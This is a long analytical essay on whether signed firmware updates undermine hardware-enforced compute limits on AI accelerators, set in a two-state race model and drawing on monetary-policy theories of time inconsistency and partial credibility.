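# Whether authorized updates undermine a hardware-enforced commitment

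## How a chip enforces a promise, and how an update changes it

A hardware-enforced commitment is a promise about how a device will be used, backed by hardware that blocks any use that would break it. Researchers in AI governance have proposed such commitments for AI accelerators, the specialized chips companies use to train large AI models. Training a leading model takes many of these chips, and only a few firms can make them, so a rule built into the chips would cover most of the training that worries governments. The best-developed proposals also include an update channel, an authorized way to change a device's code or the rules it enforces after the device has left the factory. Designers can hardly do without one, because AI changes fast and all software has bugs. But the channel also lets somebody change the promise, and people disagree about whether it then still commits anyone.

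Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have large data centres full of AI chips. Both governments think a race to build more powerful AI could end badly for everyone, but both fear losing it. State A announces that no training run on its chips will use more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of how much computing went into a model), and hopes that B will hold back too. B would accept this bargain if it expected A's limit to last. But B cannot see into A's data centres, and if A secretly trains a larger model while B waits, B may never catch up. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this a security dilemma, in which each side races because it suspects the other of racing. To reassure B, A builds the limit into its chips.

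A is the committed party, whose conduct the rule restricts. B is the relying party, which acts on the expectation that the rule will hold. The credibility of the limit is the probability B assigns to the limit holding when A would rather break it. That last condition matters because B has little to fear when A has no use for a larger run. B worries about the time when A's scientists report that one such run would put A decisively ahead.

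In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suppose that each side values winning the race about 1.5 times as highly as the existing balance of power, and that whoever breaks an agreement first wins with a probability of at most 75 percent. On those assumptions, a perceived 10 percent chance of catastrophe in an open race is about enough to keep both sides in the agreement. A quick reconstruction gives a similar figure. If the balance of power is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are each worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth at most 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 without a catastrophe. A risk of catastrophe above roughly 11 percent brings that below 1. The model is simplistic, as Aarne and Petrie say, but it shows that restraint can be in both states' interest, though B still needs a reason to believe that A will favor restraint next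 year.

### The device

The most fully worked-out design for A's chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the design and is the first part of a three-part study for ARIA, a British research funding agency. A flexHEG device pairs the AI chip with a guarantee processor, a small auxiliary computer that sits between the chip and the outside world and can read what passes in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. The guarantee processor can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done. It can also enforce a ruleset, the rules currently in force on the device, by blocking operations that would violate it. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set and update that ruleset.

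If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys inside. Designers can add a harsher response that blows microscopic fuses on the AI chip, making it useless. Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that an enclosure that only shows signs of tampering is enough for claims about past use. A promise about future use needs the harsher response, because otherwise A could follow the rule until it became inconvenient, then openly disable the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

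To enforce A's limit, the guarantee processor has to count operations across a whole cluster of chips. In Petrie and Aarne's sketch, every batch of data that one chip sends to another carries a log of the operations that may have contributed to it, and the receiving chip merges that log into its own. The run halts once the total behind a model reaches 10²⁶. The obvious way to evade the limit is to export the half-trained model and load it again as if it were fresh data, which resets the count to zero. To prevent this, they propose holding imported data back for about three months unless an auditor vouches for it. Reaching 10²⁷ operations by ten restarts would then take at least 30 months.

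### How the device checks an update

This behaviour depends on firmware, the low-level code that a device runs. Anyone who can replace the firmware can remove the limit, so a flexHEG device would have to restrict what it installs. It would do this with digital signatures, as consumer devices already do. The holder of a private key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one.

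1. During assembly, the manufacturer writes into the guarantee processor the public keys of everyone who may authorize updates.
2. When new firmware is ready, the holders of the private keys compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it.
3. The file and its signatures reach the device by any route, including a disk that someone carries into a building with no internet connection. The device recomputes the hash and tests each signature against its stored keys. It ignores unknown signers and duplicates, and accepts the update if enough valid signatures remain (one may be enough, or the design may demand k of n named signers).
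4. The device compares the version number of the new firmware with a value in its secure memory and rejects anything older. This is rollback protection.
5. At every start, the device checks the signature on its firmware before running it. This is secure boot, and it defeats an owner who simply overwrites the stored code.
6. On request, the device uses a private key of its own to sign a statement of which firmware and ruleset it is running. This is attestation, and it is the part that B sees.

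Rollback protection is needed because old versions also carry genuine signatures. Suppose that version 6 of A's firmware had no limit and version 7 introduced one. Without the protection, A could install version 7, show B the attestation, and then go back to version 6. Aarne and Petrie describe this trick and a subtler one that the protection makes possible. A state delays installing a stricter version until its rivals have installed it and cannot go back, so for a while it alone is free of the new rule. Rollback protection only prevents a return to earlier versions, so if the key-holders sign a version 8 with no limit, the device will accept it.

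Attestation depends on the key inside the chip staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that anyone who extracted that key could fake the chip's reported location. The stolen key could also be used to fake the chip's reported firmware. Even a genuine attestation covers only the moment of signing. It gives B valuable information about what A's chips are running today, but it doesn't show whether A will keep its promise next year.

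Attackers can sometimes get past secure boot by disturbing a chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature. Someone who holds the signing keys doesn't need to do this. An authorized update passes every check, because the checks verify who approved a file without examining what it does. David Dalrymple, who developed the original flexHEG concept, wanted to close this gap by having each ruleset restrict the content of future rulesets. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Engineers would need a formal language for defining concepts such as "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that had to be right the first time because nobody could ever correct it. Petrie and colleagues add that the people who set the rules might not choose to restrict themselves.

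### What exists in 2026

Much of the technology needed for checking is already on the market. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential computing for AI, reports that Intel, AMD and Arm processors offer protected execution with remote attestation, and that accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 and GB200 now do too. Users of these products have to trust the vendor's hardware. That works better for a cloud customer than for state B, which might have to trust a company under A's jurisdiction.

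Hardware enforcement of a compute limit remains a proposal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorts twenty mechanisms by feasibility and places on-chip metering, including flexHEG, among ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne do mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use, but that is far less than a device that can halt a training run. H100 chips already contain counters for floating-point operations, but they were built for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined adversary. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before such chips are widespread enough. A rival design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would scatter thousands of small security blocks through each chip, each able to stop the chip from working. According to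 Ansari, 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

There is some demand for the features such a commitment needs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) advises buyers of accelerators to write attestation and tamper protection into their contracts early, because designers must include these features before the final design goes to the factory. In the United States, the nearest thing to a legal mandate is the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of AI chips. The committee text of March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the government up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and periodic audits would count as one. The American semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately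 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told one of the sponsors in private that they could implement them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders agreed late in 2026 to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. The bill addresses where chips end up, not how much training they may do, and no chip on sale enforces a limit like A's.

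Even a perfect device would restrict only the chips that contain it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will run for years with few or no guarantees. A state with its own chip industry could also go back to making unrestricted chips. Aarne and Petrie treat that as a gradual exit that gives others time to react. A signed update could allow a much faster exit.

### What an update can change

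An update can change the enforcement code, such as the routine that counts operations. It can change the rule itself, for example by raising A's limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. It can also change the rule for making updates, by altering which keys the device accepts or how many signatures it requires. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring different levels of approval for different changes. For example, a simple majority might be enough to change a parameter within an agreed range, while replacing the whole system would require a supermajority.

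The boundary between code and rule is easy to cross, though. An update could leave the figure of 10²⁶ alone but remove the three-month delay on imported data, a change the release notes might describe as a performance fix. A could then chain ten runs together with hardly a pause, so the limit would be gone even though the wording of the rule was unchanged.

A change to the list of signers can look even more harmless. If an update adds two new keys and A secretly controls both, the chip behaves as before on the day of installation, but A may later be able to approve anything it likes. The off-switch design prevents this by storing its public keys in memory that the factory sets permanently. The drawback is that nobody can replace a key after a thief has copied it.

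### Two promises on one channel

The amender is the person or group who must authorize an update. In A's case, the amender could break the owner's promise to outsiders that the limits on these chips will not get looser. If outsiders hold some of the keys, the rule-makers also promise the owner that the limits will not get arbitrarily tighter. The rule-makers are the committed party in this second promise and the owner is the relying party, the reverse of their roles in the first.

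The owner has reason to want that second promise. Aarne and Petrie imagine a coalition with a controlling share of the votes approving a rule to throttle the type of chip or model that one state mainly uses. They also describe a state that secretly gets around the restrictions on its own chips, then withholds its signature from any further change so that its rivals stay bound. They think the mere possibility of such moves could make an enforced ruleset unacceptable to many important states. If A finds the rules on its chips unacceptable for this reason, it will never install the limit, and B will have nothing to rely on.

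The chip checks an update's signature the same way whether the update raises or lowers A's limit, but A will gladly install the first kind and has every reason not to install the second. To enforce unwelcome updates, designers propose that a device should lock, or switch to a restrictive baseline ruleset, unless it receives fresh authorization every few months. This gives the rule-makers power over A that they would not otherwise have, and A would want a promise about that power.

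The risk to each state therefore depends on who the amender is. If B alone held the signing key, B would not have to worry about a looser limit, but A would have to accept any limit B set. If both had to sign, each could veto the other's changes. In the simplest case, A's government holds the only key. A is then both the amender and the committed party, so the limit lasts only as long as A chooses not to sign a new one.

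## The strict view: a rule its holder can amend commits no one

Suppose A's chips work exactly as their designers intended. Nobody can open the enclosure, overwrite the firmware or fake an attestation, and A's government holds the only signing key. On the strict view, A has still committed itself to nothing. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A can raise or remove the limit whenever it likes, at no cost to itself.
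2. At some point A will probably want a training run above the limit, and B can see this coming.
3. When that happens, A will do what it then prefers.
4. B knows all of this.
5. Therefore B should expect the limit to vanish as soon as it matters, and should plan as if A's chips had no limit at all.

This argument holds even if A is honest, because its leaders can mean what they announced and still sign an update when their scientists report that one larger run would put A decisively ahead. Stronger tamper protection wouldn't reassure B, because A can lift the limit without tampering. And if A has kept the limit for three years without wanting a larger run, B has learned little about what A will do when it does want one.

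The limit may still be useful inside A. A company with a data centre there doesn't hold the key, so the rule binds the company as firmly as the government wants. The strict view concerns only the key-holder's promise to outsiders.

### Hobbes and Schelling

Thomas Hobbes made this argument about sovereigns in *Leviathan* (1651). He held that a sovereign is not subject to the laws of his own state, because he can repeal any law that troubles him and so was already free of it. "He that can bind, can release," Hobbes wrote, and nobody can be bound to himself alone. This conclusion suited Hobbes, who wanted a sovereign whom nobody could overrule, but it is a problem for A, which wants B to believe that it is bound.

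Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. In one of his examples, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying that $16,000 is his limit does him little good, because anyone would say that. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, and the seller can see that he won't do it. If the buyer could cancel the bet whenever he liked, the seller would ignore it. A's limit is like a bet the buyer can cancel, because the key is in A's own safe.

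### Why a well-meaning government breaks its own rule

A sensible government may later want to drop a limit like A's, even if the limit was a good idea when announced. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can happen even if nobody's aims change and nothing unexpected occurs. Their proof needs only two periods. Let p₁ and p₂ be the government's policy in each period, and x₁ and x₂ what the public does. Everyone agrees on a measure of welfare, S(x₁, x₂, p₁, p₂). The public looks ahead, so its behaviour in the first period, x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂), depends on the policy it expects in the second. Its behaviour in the second period is x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂).

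If the government can fix p₂ in advance, the best choice satisfies

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) + (∂X₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The long final term is the effect of the second period's policy on what people do in the first. If the government waits and chooses p₂ when the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened. Nothing the government does can alter it, so the final term drops out and the government solves

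∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) = 0.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what has already happened and that later choices will be made the same way. The consistent policy usually differs from the one the government would have fixed in advance. The two are the same only if expectations of the later policy, p₂, don't affect people's earlier decisions, x₁, or if those decisions don't affect welfare.

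For A, p₂ is next year's limit and x₁ is B's decision this year about whether to race. Today A wants a low limit next year, partly because B will hold back this year if it expects one. By next year B will already have held back, so A will no longer have that reason to keep the limit low.

Kydland and Prescott illustrate the problem with a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, but if people do build, the government will find it worthwhile to put up dams and levees. People know this, so without a law against building they move in, and the government then puts them up. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected that would have put less effort into inventing.

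Economists call this time inconsistency, and it does not depend on bad motives. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2004), in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics*, stresses that the government in the model has the same goals as its citizens. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) explains that the problem requires people to care now about what the government will do later, and their current actions to affect others. A chip limit meets both conditions, since B's decision depends on A's future conduct and B's restraint benefits A. Stokey also notes that an incentive to mislead is unsurprising when the two sides have conflicting aims. A and B are rivals, so B has more reason to distrust A than Kydland and Prescott's citizens had to distrust their government.

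Kydland and Prescott's paper supplies the strict view with its best argument, but they end it by recommending rules that a legislature can still change. They wanted simple rules, so that everyone would notice a deviation, and institutions that made the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years.

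### What discretion costs

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put a price on the missing commitment. In their model a central bank chooses inflation, π, after the public has formed an expectation of it, πᵉ, and signed wage contracts accordingly. The cost to society in each period is

z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), with a and b both positive.

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation, which raises output, lowers unemployment, and shrinks the real value of government debt. American public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, and Barro and Gordon calculate that each unexpected 1 percent of inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

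Under discretion, the bank takes πᵉ as given and minimizes z. A little more inflation adds aπ to z and subtracts b, so the bank stops where aπ = b and chooses π = b/a, whatever the public expects. The public can do the same calculation, so it expects πᵉ = b/a, and the surprise, π − πᵉ, is zero. Output is no higher than it would have been without inflation, but society bears a loss of b²/(2a).

Under a binding rule, the public knows that inflation will be whatever the rule prescribes, so the surprise term is always zero. The best rule is then π = 0, which makes the loss zero too.

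The bank might be tempted to announce the rule and then ignore it. If the public expected zero inflation, the bank's best choice would still be b/a, and this time the inflation would surprise the public. The cost would be (a/2)(b/a)² − b(b/a) = −b²/2a, which is lower than the cost under the rule. In the table below, a is 0.5 and b is 2, so discretionary inflation is 4 percent.

| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost | Cost in the example |
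|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank surprises a trusting public | 0 | b/a | −b²/2a | −4 |
| A binding rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | b/a | b/a | b²/2a | 4 |

The bank would most like to surprise a trusting public with inflation. Everyone knows this, so the public doesn't trust the bank, and the bank ends up with 4 percent inflation and no boom, which is worse than if it had been given no choice.

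If this bank has a rule of zero inflation that it can amend without penalty, it faces the same z as before once people have signed their wage contracts, because the rule adds no penalty for choosing b/a. The public therefore expects b/a, just as it would without a rule. A penalty for amending would add a term to z and change the answer, but the strict view is about a rule without one. An earlier paper, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981), defined discretion as the kind of rule that gives no guarantees about the government's future behaviour. By that definition, A's hardware-enforced limit is discretion.

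Some economists deny that a central bank with discretion must behave this way. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argues that a bank can respond to booms and slumps without letting average inflation rise, even if nothing forces it to. Bibow (2001), in *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence*, goes further and calls time inconsistency a non-issue in real monetary policy. He objects that the model needs a policymaker who can see that unemployment will settle at its natural rate but is foolish enough to keep trying to push it lower.

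McCallum disputes the premise that the amender will do what it then prefers, and Bibow disputes the claim that it would prefer something so futile. Bibow's objection has some force for central bankers, but I doubt it carries over to chips. A government that wants a decisive lead over its rival isn't confused about what is achievable, because if B has held back, A's larger run may put it ahead. McCallum's point carries over better, since A might keep its word. But B can't tell in advance whether A is a government that will keep its word or one that won't.

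### The compute limit, solved backwards

The same reasoning gives a definite answer for A and B when applied backward from the last decision. Suppose B decides this year whether to hold back or race, and A decides next year whether to sign an update that removes its limit. Aarne and Petrie's values again are 1 for the balance of power, 1.5 for victory, and 0 for defeat or catastrophe, and whoever breaks away first has a 75 percent chance of victory. Suppose A's leaders put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 5 percent, while B's leaders put it at 20 percent.

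If B has held back, keeping the limit is worth 1 to A. Removing it is worth 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.95, or about 1.07, so A signs.

B can work this out a year earlier. If B holds back, A will break away and B will have to chase, which is worth 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.30. If B races at once, it gets 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, so it races. If nobody could remove the limit, B would hold back, because restraint would be worth 1.

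A is also worse off. It is now chasing B, which is worth about 0.36 to it, whereas a permanent limit would have given it 1. A kept the key to have an extra option, and lost almost two-thirds of that value because B knew about the option. This is the Barro and Gordon result again, with a race in place of inflation.

The outcome depends on A being tempted to drop the limit. If A estimates the risk of catastrophe at more than roughly 11 percent, it would keep the limit and B could safely hold back. But A's estimate can change. Its scientists might report good progress on safety, the estimate might fall from 15 percent to 5, and by June A would want to drop a limit it had sincerely wanted in January.

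Adding more years doesn't make the limit hold if both sides know there is a last one. In the last year A will sign, so B won't wait for it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the year before, so A signs then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Kydland and Prescott point out that backward induction can't start when there is no final period, and in an open-ended relationship the fear of losing a good reputation can sometimes lead a party to keep its promise. This is unlikely to work in a race for a decisive lead, because the run that breaks the limit might also leave B unable to retaliate.

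### Giving the key to someone else

The obvious remedy is for A to hand over the key. The economist Carl Walsh proposed the same kind of remedy for central banks, a contract under which, as al-Nowaihi and Levine describe it, the bank's income depends on how output and inflation turn out. In the model above, the government could fine the bank b for each point of inflation. An extra point would then add aπ + b to the bank's losses and only b to its gains, so the bank would choose zero inflation.

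McCallum replied that such contracts "merely relocate" the temptation, and he repeated the argument in *Crucial issues concerning central bank independence* (1996). The government has to enforce the fine, and once the public has signed wage contracts expecting zero inflation, the government would like a surprise as much as the bank did. It can waive the fine, let the bank inflate, and collect the whole gain of b²/2a, the same 4 that made the contract necessary. The bank and the government together therefore can't commit to zero inflation any more than the bank could alone.

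Al-Nowaihi and Levine agree that the contract loses its credibility because circumstances will arise in which everyone who signed it would benefit from renegotiating. Its one advantage, in their view, is that the public may easily notice a renegotiation and the government may care about its reputation. Giordani and Spagnolo object to McCallum in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, and look to constitutions for a reason to think a government can commit to the arrangement. Their reply seems fair where changing the arrangement requires the consent of people outside the government, but McCallum's argument applies where the bank and the government can change it between themselves.

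A national chip-security agency that holds the signing key would be the equivalent of Walsh's contract for A's chips. Its director would lose his job if he signed a higher limit without good cause. This might make A's ministers feel bound, but B would notice that the same ministers appoint the director and can change the law that created the agency. Until B learns of something that stops them from using those powers to raise the limit, it should treat the agency and the government as a single party that can amend the rule.

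An update can also undermine the commitment by changing whose approval the device requires for later updates. Suppose there are seven signers, three of them controlled by A, and any change to the compute limit needs five signatures. Keys get lost or stolen, so the designers let any three signers change the list of signers to replace keys quickly. A uses its three keys to replace the other four signers' keys with new keys of its own. It then removes the limit with seven valid signatures.

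Every step was authorized, and no one broke the rule that five signers must approve a higher limit. B had read that rule and felt safe, but three signers were enough to get rid of the limit. To learn who can break A's promise, B has to find the smallest group that could remove the limit through any sequence of valid updates.

Requiring five signatures for changes to the list would close this gap, but B would then have to ask who could assemble five. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that anyone who puts the laws above the sovereign must also put a judge above the sovereign to enforce them. That judge is then the new sovereign and needs a judge of his own, and so on without end. On a chip, the regress stops either at a group of people whose decision nobody can block or at code that nobody can change. Petrie and Aarne accept that a commitment never to install certain kinds of update would need some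 unmodifiable structure in the device's logic, and they warn that this makes later rules harder to enforce.

### Promises their makers amended

Legislatures offer many examples because they can repeal the rules they make. *Time Consistency*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, discusses an American bill that would have banned the government from rescuing failing banks. It predicts that the ban would fail because, in a crisis, legislators would pass a new law to permit a bailout, as Congress did in 2008, rather than accept a financial collapse. Large banks foresee this and take more risk today. The post's preferred remedy is to make banks hold enough capital that letting one fail would no longer be a disaster, which reduces the temptation to rescue them without changing the legislature's powers.

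A closer case is the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. The policy is a set of published rules about the safeguards Anthropic will have in place as its models become more capable. In an earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. A full rewrite, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

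The new condition makes the company's reasoning fairly clear. A developer that stops while its rivals carry on loses ground to them, and the world may be no safer if those rivals are less careful. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Critics object that an exception for close rivals removes the pledge when outsiders most need it, because a company gives up little by pausing when it is far ahead and a great deal when its rivals are close.

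Both sides can be right. Pausing alone may have become a bad idea, but time inconsistency is exactly this situation, in which a commitment no longer seems worth keeping to the party that made it. The pledge restricted Anthropic, which had made it and could rewrite it. It was also foreseeable that competition would be the reason to do so. If the pledge had been built into the company's chips and the company held the key, it could have removed the pledge with one signature.

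But this one case doesn't show that the pledge had no effect while it lasted. A company may prepare safeguards earlier because it has promised to, even if it later withdraws the promise. The rewrite was also public, so anyone relying on the old version could find out that it no longer applied, which was much better for them than a secret breach would have been.

### When the amender is not the committed party

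The strict conclusion holds only if the amender and the committed party are the same, the temptation is foreseeable, and amending the rule has no downside for the amender. All three conditions are met in A's case. Changing who holds the key can remove the first condition, but only if the change is real.

If B holds the key, or if A and B must both sign, A can't act on its own wish for a larger run. B will approve a higher limit only if it also prefers one, so it would have nothing to complain about. But a third state, C, might complain if it has also held back because it trusted the limit but has no key. A and B could agree to lift the limit and leave C behind. This is the renegotiation that al-Nowaihi and Levine worried about, with C in the position of the public. So a rule can commit A to B without committing A to anyone else.

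The chip-security agency, by contrast, is separate from A only on paper. A private chipmaker in A's territory would be little better if A's government could order it to sign updates. In both cases the strict argument still applies, because A can change the rule by giving one extra instruction.

An independent body is harder to judge. Suppose an international agency holds the key and A can't give it orders. The agency may not be tempted to change the rule, since it gains nothing from a larger run. But if A pays a third of the agency's budget, B can expect A to have some influence over it. B then has to estimate the probability that the agency will give in, which may be somewhere between zero and one.

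If A keeps the key, the limit has no credibility even when nobody can foresee a temptation to break it, since A could drop it whenever it wanted to. B might still hold back because it thinks A will probably never want to break the limit. That can be a good reason for restraint, but B would have the same reason if A's chips had no limit.

The assumption that amendment is free is the easiest of the three to deny, even when A alone holds the key. In the race above, A gained only about 0.07 by signing. Any larger penalty would have kept the limit in place, and B, knowing this, would have held back.

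## The graded view: credibility depends on how likely and how costly amendment is

In the race between A and B, a small penalty for signing would have been enough to keep the limit in place, even with A holding the only key. On the graded view, commitments in general vary in strength, depending on how much the amender would lose by amending and how likely the amender is to want an amendment enough to accept that loss.

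Someone who takes this view can fully accept the strict argument about a rule that its holder can amend without effort or penalty. The two sides disagree about how many rules are like that, and about how much good a rule can do if it will probably, but not certainly, hold.

### Overriding a central banker

Susanne Lohmann formalized this idea in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). She built on the economist Kenneth Rogoff's proposal that a government can reduce inflation by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Such a banker is too inflexible when something goes badly wrong, such as a sudden jump in the price of oil. Lohmann therefore lets the government override the banker at a cost c.

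The public first forms its expectations and signs wage contracts. Then a shock hits the economy, the banker chooses an inflation rate, and the government either accepts that rate or incurs c to set its own.

Suppose that, after seeing the shock, the government wants inflation of π_G but the banker chooses π. The government's loss from accepting the banker's choice is h(π_G − π)², where h measures how much the government minds the gap between the two rates. It overrides the banker only if this loss is greater than c, so the gap must be wider than √(c/h).

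If h is 1 and c is 4, the government will tolerate a gap of up to 2 percentage points. After a mild shock, it might want inflation of 3 percent when the banker wants 2, and the banker sets 2. After a severe shock, it might want 7 percent when the banker wants 3. The banker knows that 3 would provoke an override, so he chooses 5, the lowest rate the government will tolerate. The government therefore never has to override the banker, but its power to do so has changed the policy.

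If c were zero, the government would override the banker whenever they disagreed, and the public would expect the high inflation that comes with discretion. If c were infinite, the banker's rigid policy would prevail even in a catastrophe. Lohmann shows that the best value of c lies between these extremes. The public can then expect low inflation in ordinary times, with a small allowance for emergencies.

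In the case of A's chips, the model gives some support to the national chip-security agency, which the strict view rejected. If firing the director would cause a scandal, A's ministers won't do it for a small gain. But the absence of firings should give B little reassurance, because a director who expects to be fired for refusing may voluntarily sign a higher limit, as the banker did in choosing 5 percent.

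The model also takes c as given. McCallum's complaint about central bank contracts applies here too, because the ministers can waive a cost that they impose on themselves. They would find it harder to waive one that depends on other people's reactions. Halac and Yared, in *Inflation Targeting under Political Pressure*, study a central bank that can't commit itself and faces political pressure that nobody else can observe. Extreme pressure can set off a temporary period of high inflation, and the threat of such a period keeps inflation low the rest of the time. For A, the equivalent would be a few years in which no other state believed its promises.

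### From a cost to a probability

B needs to turn A's cost into a probability and can use the race to do it. Let r be A's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. With the same values as before, A gains 0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − r) − 1, or 0.125 − 1.125r, by signing after B has held back. A signs only if this gain is greater than c.

B doesn't know what r will be next year. Suppose B thinks every value from 0 to 20 percent is equally likely.

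| Cost to A of signing | A signs if its estimate of the risk is below | Probability that A signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 6.7% | 33% |
| 0.10 | 2.2% | 11% |
| 0.125 | never signs | 0% |

Even if signing costs A nothing, B sees a 44 percent chance that the limit will last the year, but only because A may fear catastrophe too much to want a race. The higher the cost, the fewer the cases in which A would sign.

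These figures depend on how much A wants to win. If victory came to be worth 2 instead of 1.5, A would gain 0.5 − 1.5r by signing, and a cost of 0.125 would not deter A if it estimated the risk at below 25 percent. Such a rise in the value of victory is the chip equivalent of Lohmann's extreme shock. B therefore has to consider how large A's temptation could become, because a cost that deters A in most years may fail when the temptation is unusually large.

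### A plan that lasts until somebody drops it

Another approach starts from the probability of an amendment, regardless of the reasons for it. William Roberds introduced the technique in 1987, in a model where one administration replaces another at random times. Schaumburg and Tambalotti developed it into a theory of what they call quasi-commitment in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (2003).

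In Schaumburg and Tambalotti's model, a central banker announces a plan and sticks to it while in office. Each quarter, with probability α, a new banker arrives, drops the old plan and announces a new one. The public knows α and takes it into account. If α is 1, no plan outlasts the quarter and the result is discretion. If α is 0, the first plan lasts forever. In between, a plan lasts 1/α quarters on average, and they use this expected life as their measure of credibility.

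Their banker isn't trying to create a boom by surprise, as the one in Barro and Gordon's model was. Average inflation is zero whatever the value of α. Commitment is useful because of shocks that push up firms' costs, to which inflation responds as follows:

πₜ = κxₜ + (1 − α)βE[πₜ₊₁ | the plan survives] + uₜ.

Here π is inflation, x is output relative to its efficient level, u is the shock, and κ and β are constants. Firms set today's prices partly according to the inflation they expect next quarter, so a banker who can promise a long, mild recession with slightly falling prices reduces inflation at once. Without such a promise, the banker has to cause a sharp recession immediately. The factor 1 − α weakens the promise's effect to account for the chance that a successor drops it. With β at 0.99, a promise to reduce next quarter's inflation by one point reduces today's by 0.99 points under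 full commitment. If plans last six quarters on average, it still reduces today's inflation by 0.825 points.

The promise is time-inconsistent because once the shock has passed, the recession has no further use. A new banker ends it immediately.

Schaumburg and Tambalotti use values from a standard model of American monetary policy, setting κ to 0.1 and the weight on output in the bank's losses to 0.048, against 1 for inflation. A plan expected to last six quarters closes 78 percent of the welfare gap between discretion and full commitment, which they report as roughly 75 percent. They conclude that most of the gains from commitment come at fairly low levels of credibility. The table below adds the quarterly probability that the bank keeps its plan, 1 − α, and a second case in which output matters as much as inflation.

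| Weight on output | Expected life of the plan | Probability of keeping it each quarter | Share of the gains from commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 quarters | 50% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 3 quarters | 67% | 57% |
| 0.05 | 6 quarters | 83% | 78% |
| 0.05 | 14 quarters | 93% | 90% |
| 1 | 4 quarters | 75% | 29% |
| 1 | 8 quarters | 88% | 52% |
| 1 | 19 quarters | 95% | 76% |
| 1 | 50 quarters | 98% | 90% |

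This result supports the graded view, since a promise that will probably be gone in two years can provide most of the benefit of a permanent one. But it may not carry over to A and B. A plan with an expected life of six quarters has only a 48 percent chance of surviving a year. It probably works well in this model because the shocks are brief, so the promises that help most concern the next few quarters. B has to rely on A's limit for years, and a plan with a six-quarter expected life has less than a 3 percent chance of surviving for five years.

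Schaumburg and Tambalotti also acknowledge that their model assumes credibility rather than explaining it. The probability α stays the same however strongly the banker is tempted. They mention that α could instead stand for the probability of an unusually large shock, which would bring the model closer to Lohmann's. Either way, the model measures the value of a given level of credibility but doesn't show B how to determine A's level.

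### Is a little credibility worth much?

The Barro and Gordon model gives a different answer to the same question. Suppose the bank has a rule of zero inflation, but with probability p it will be free to set the rule aside after the public has signed its wage contracts. If it is free, it chooses inflation of b/a, as before. The public therefore expects inflation of p·b/a, and there are two possible outcomes:

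- With probability 1 − p, the rule holds. Inflation is zero, which is lower than people expected, and the cost is p·b²/a.
- With probability p, the bank sets the rule aside. The cost is b²/(2a) − (1 − p)·b²/a.

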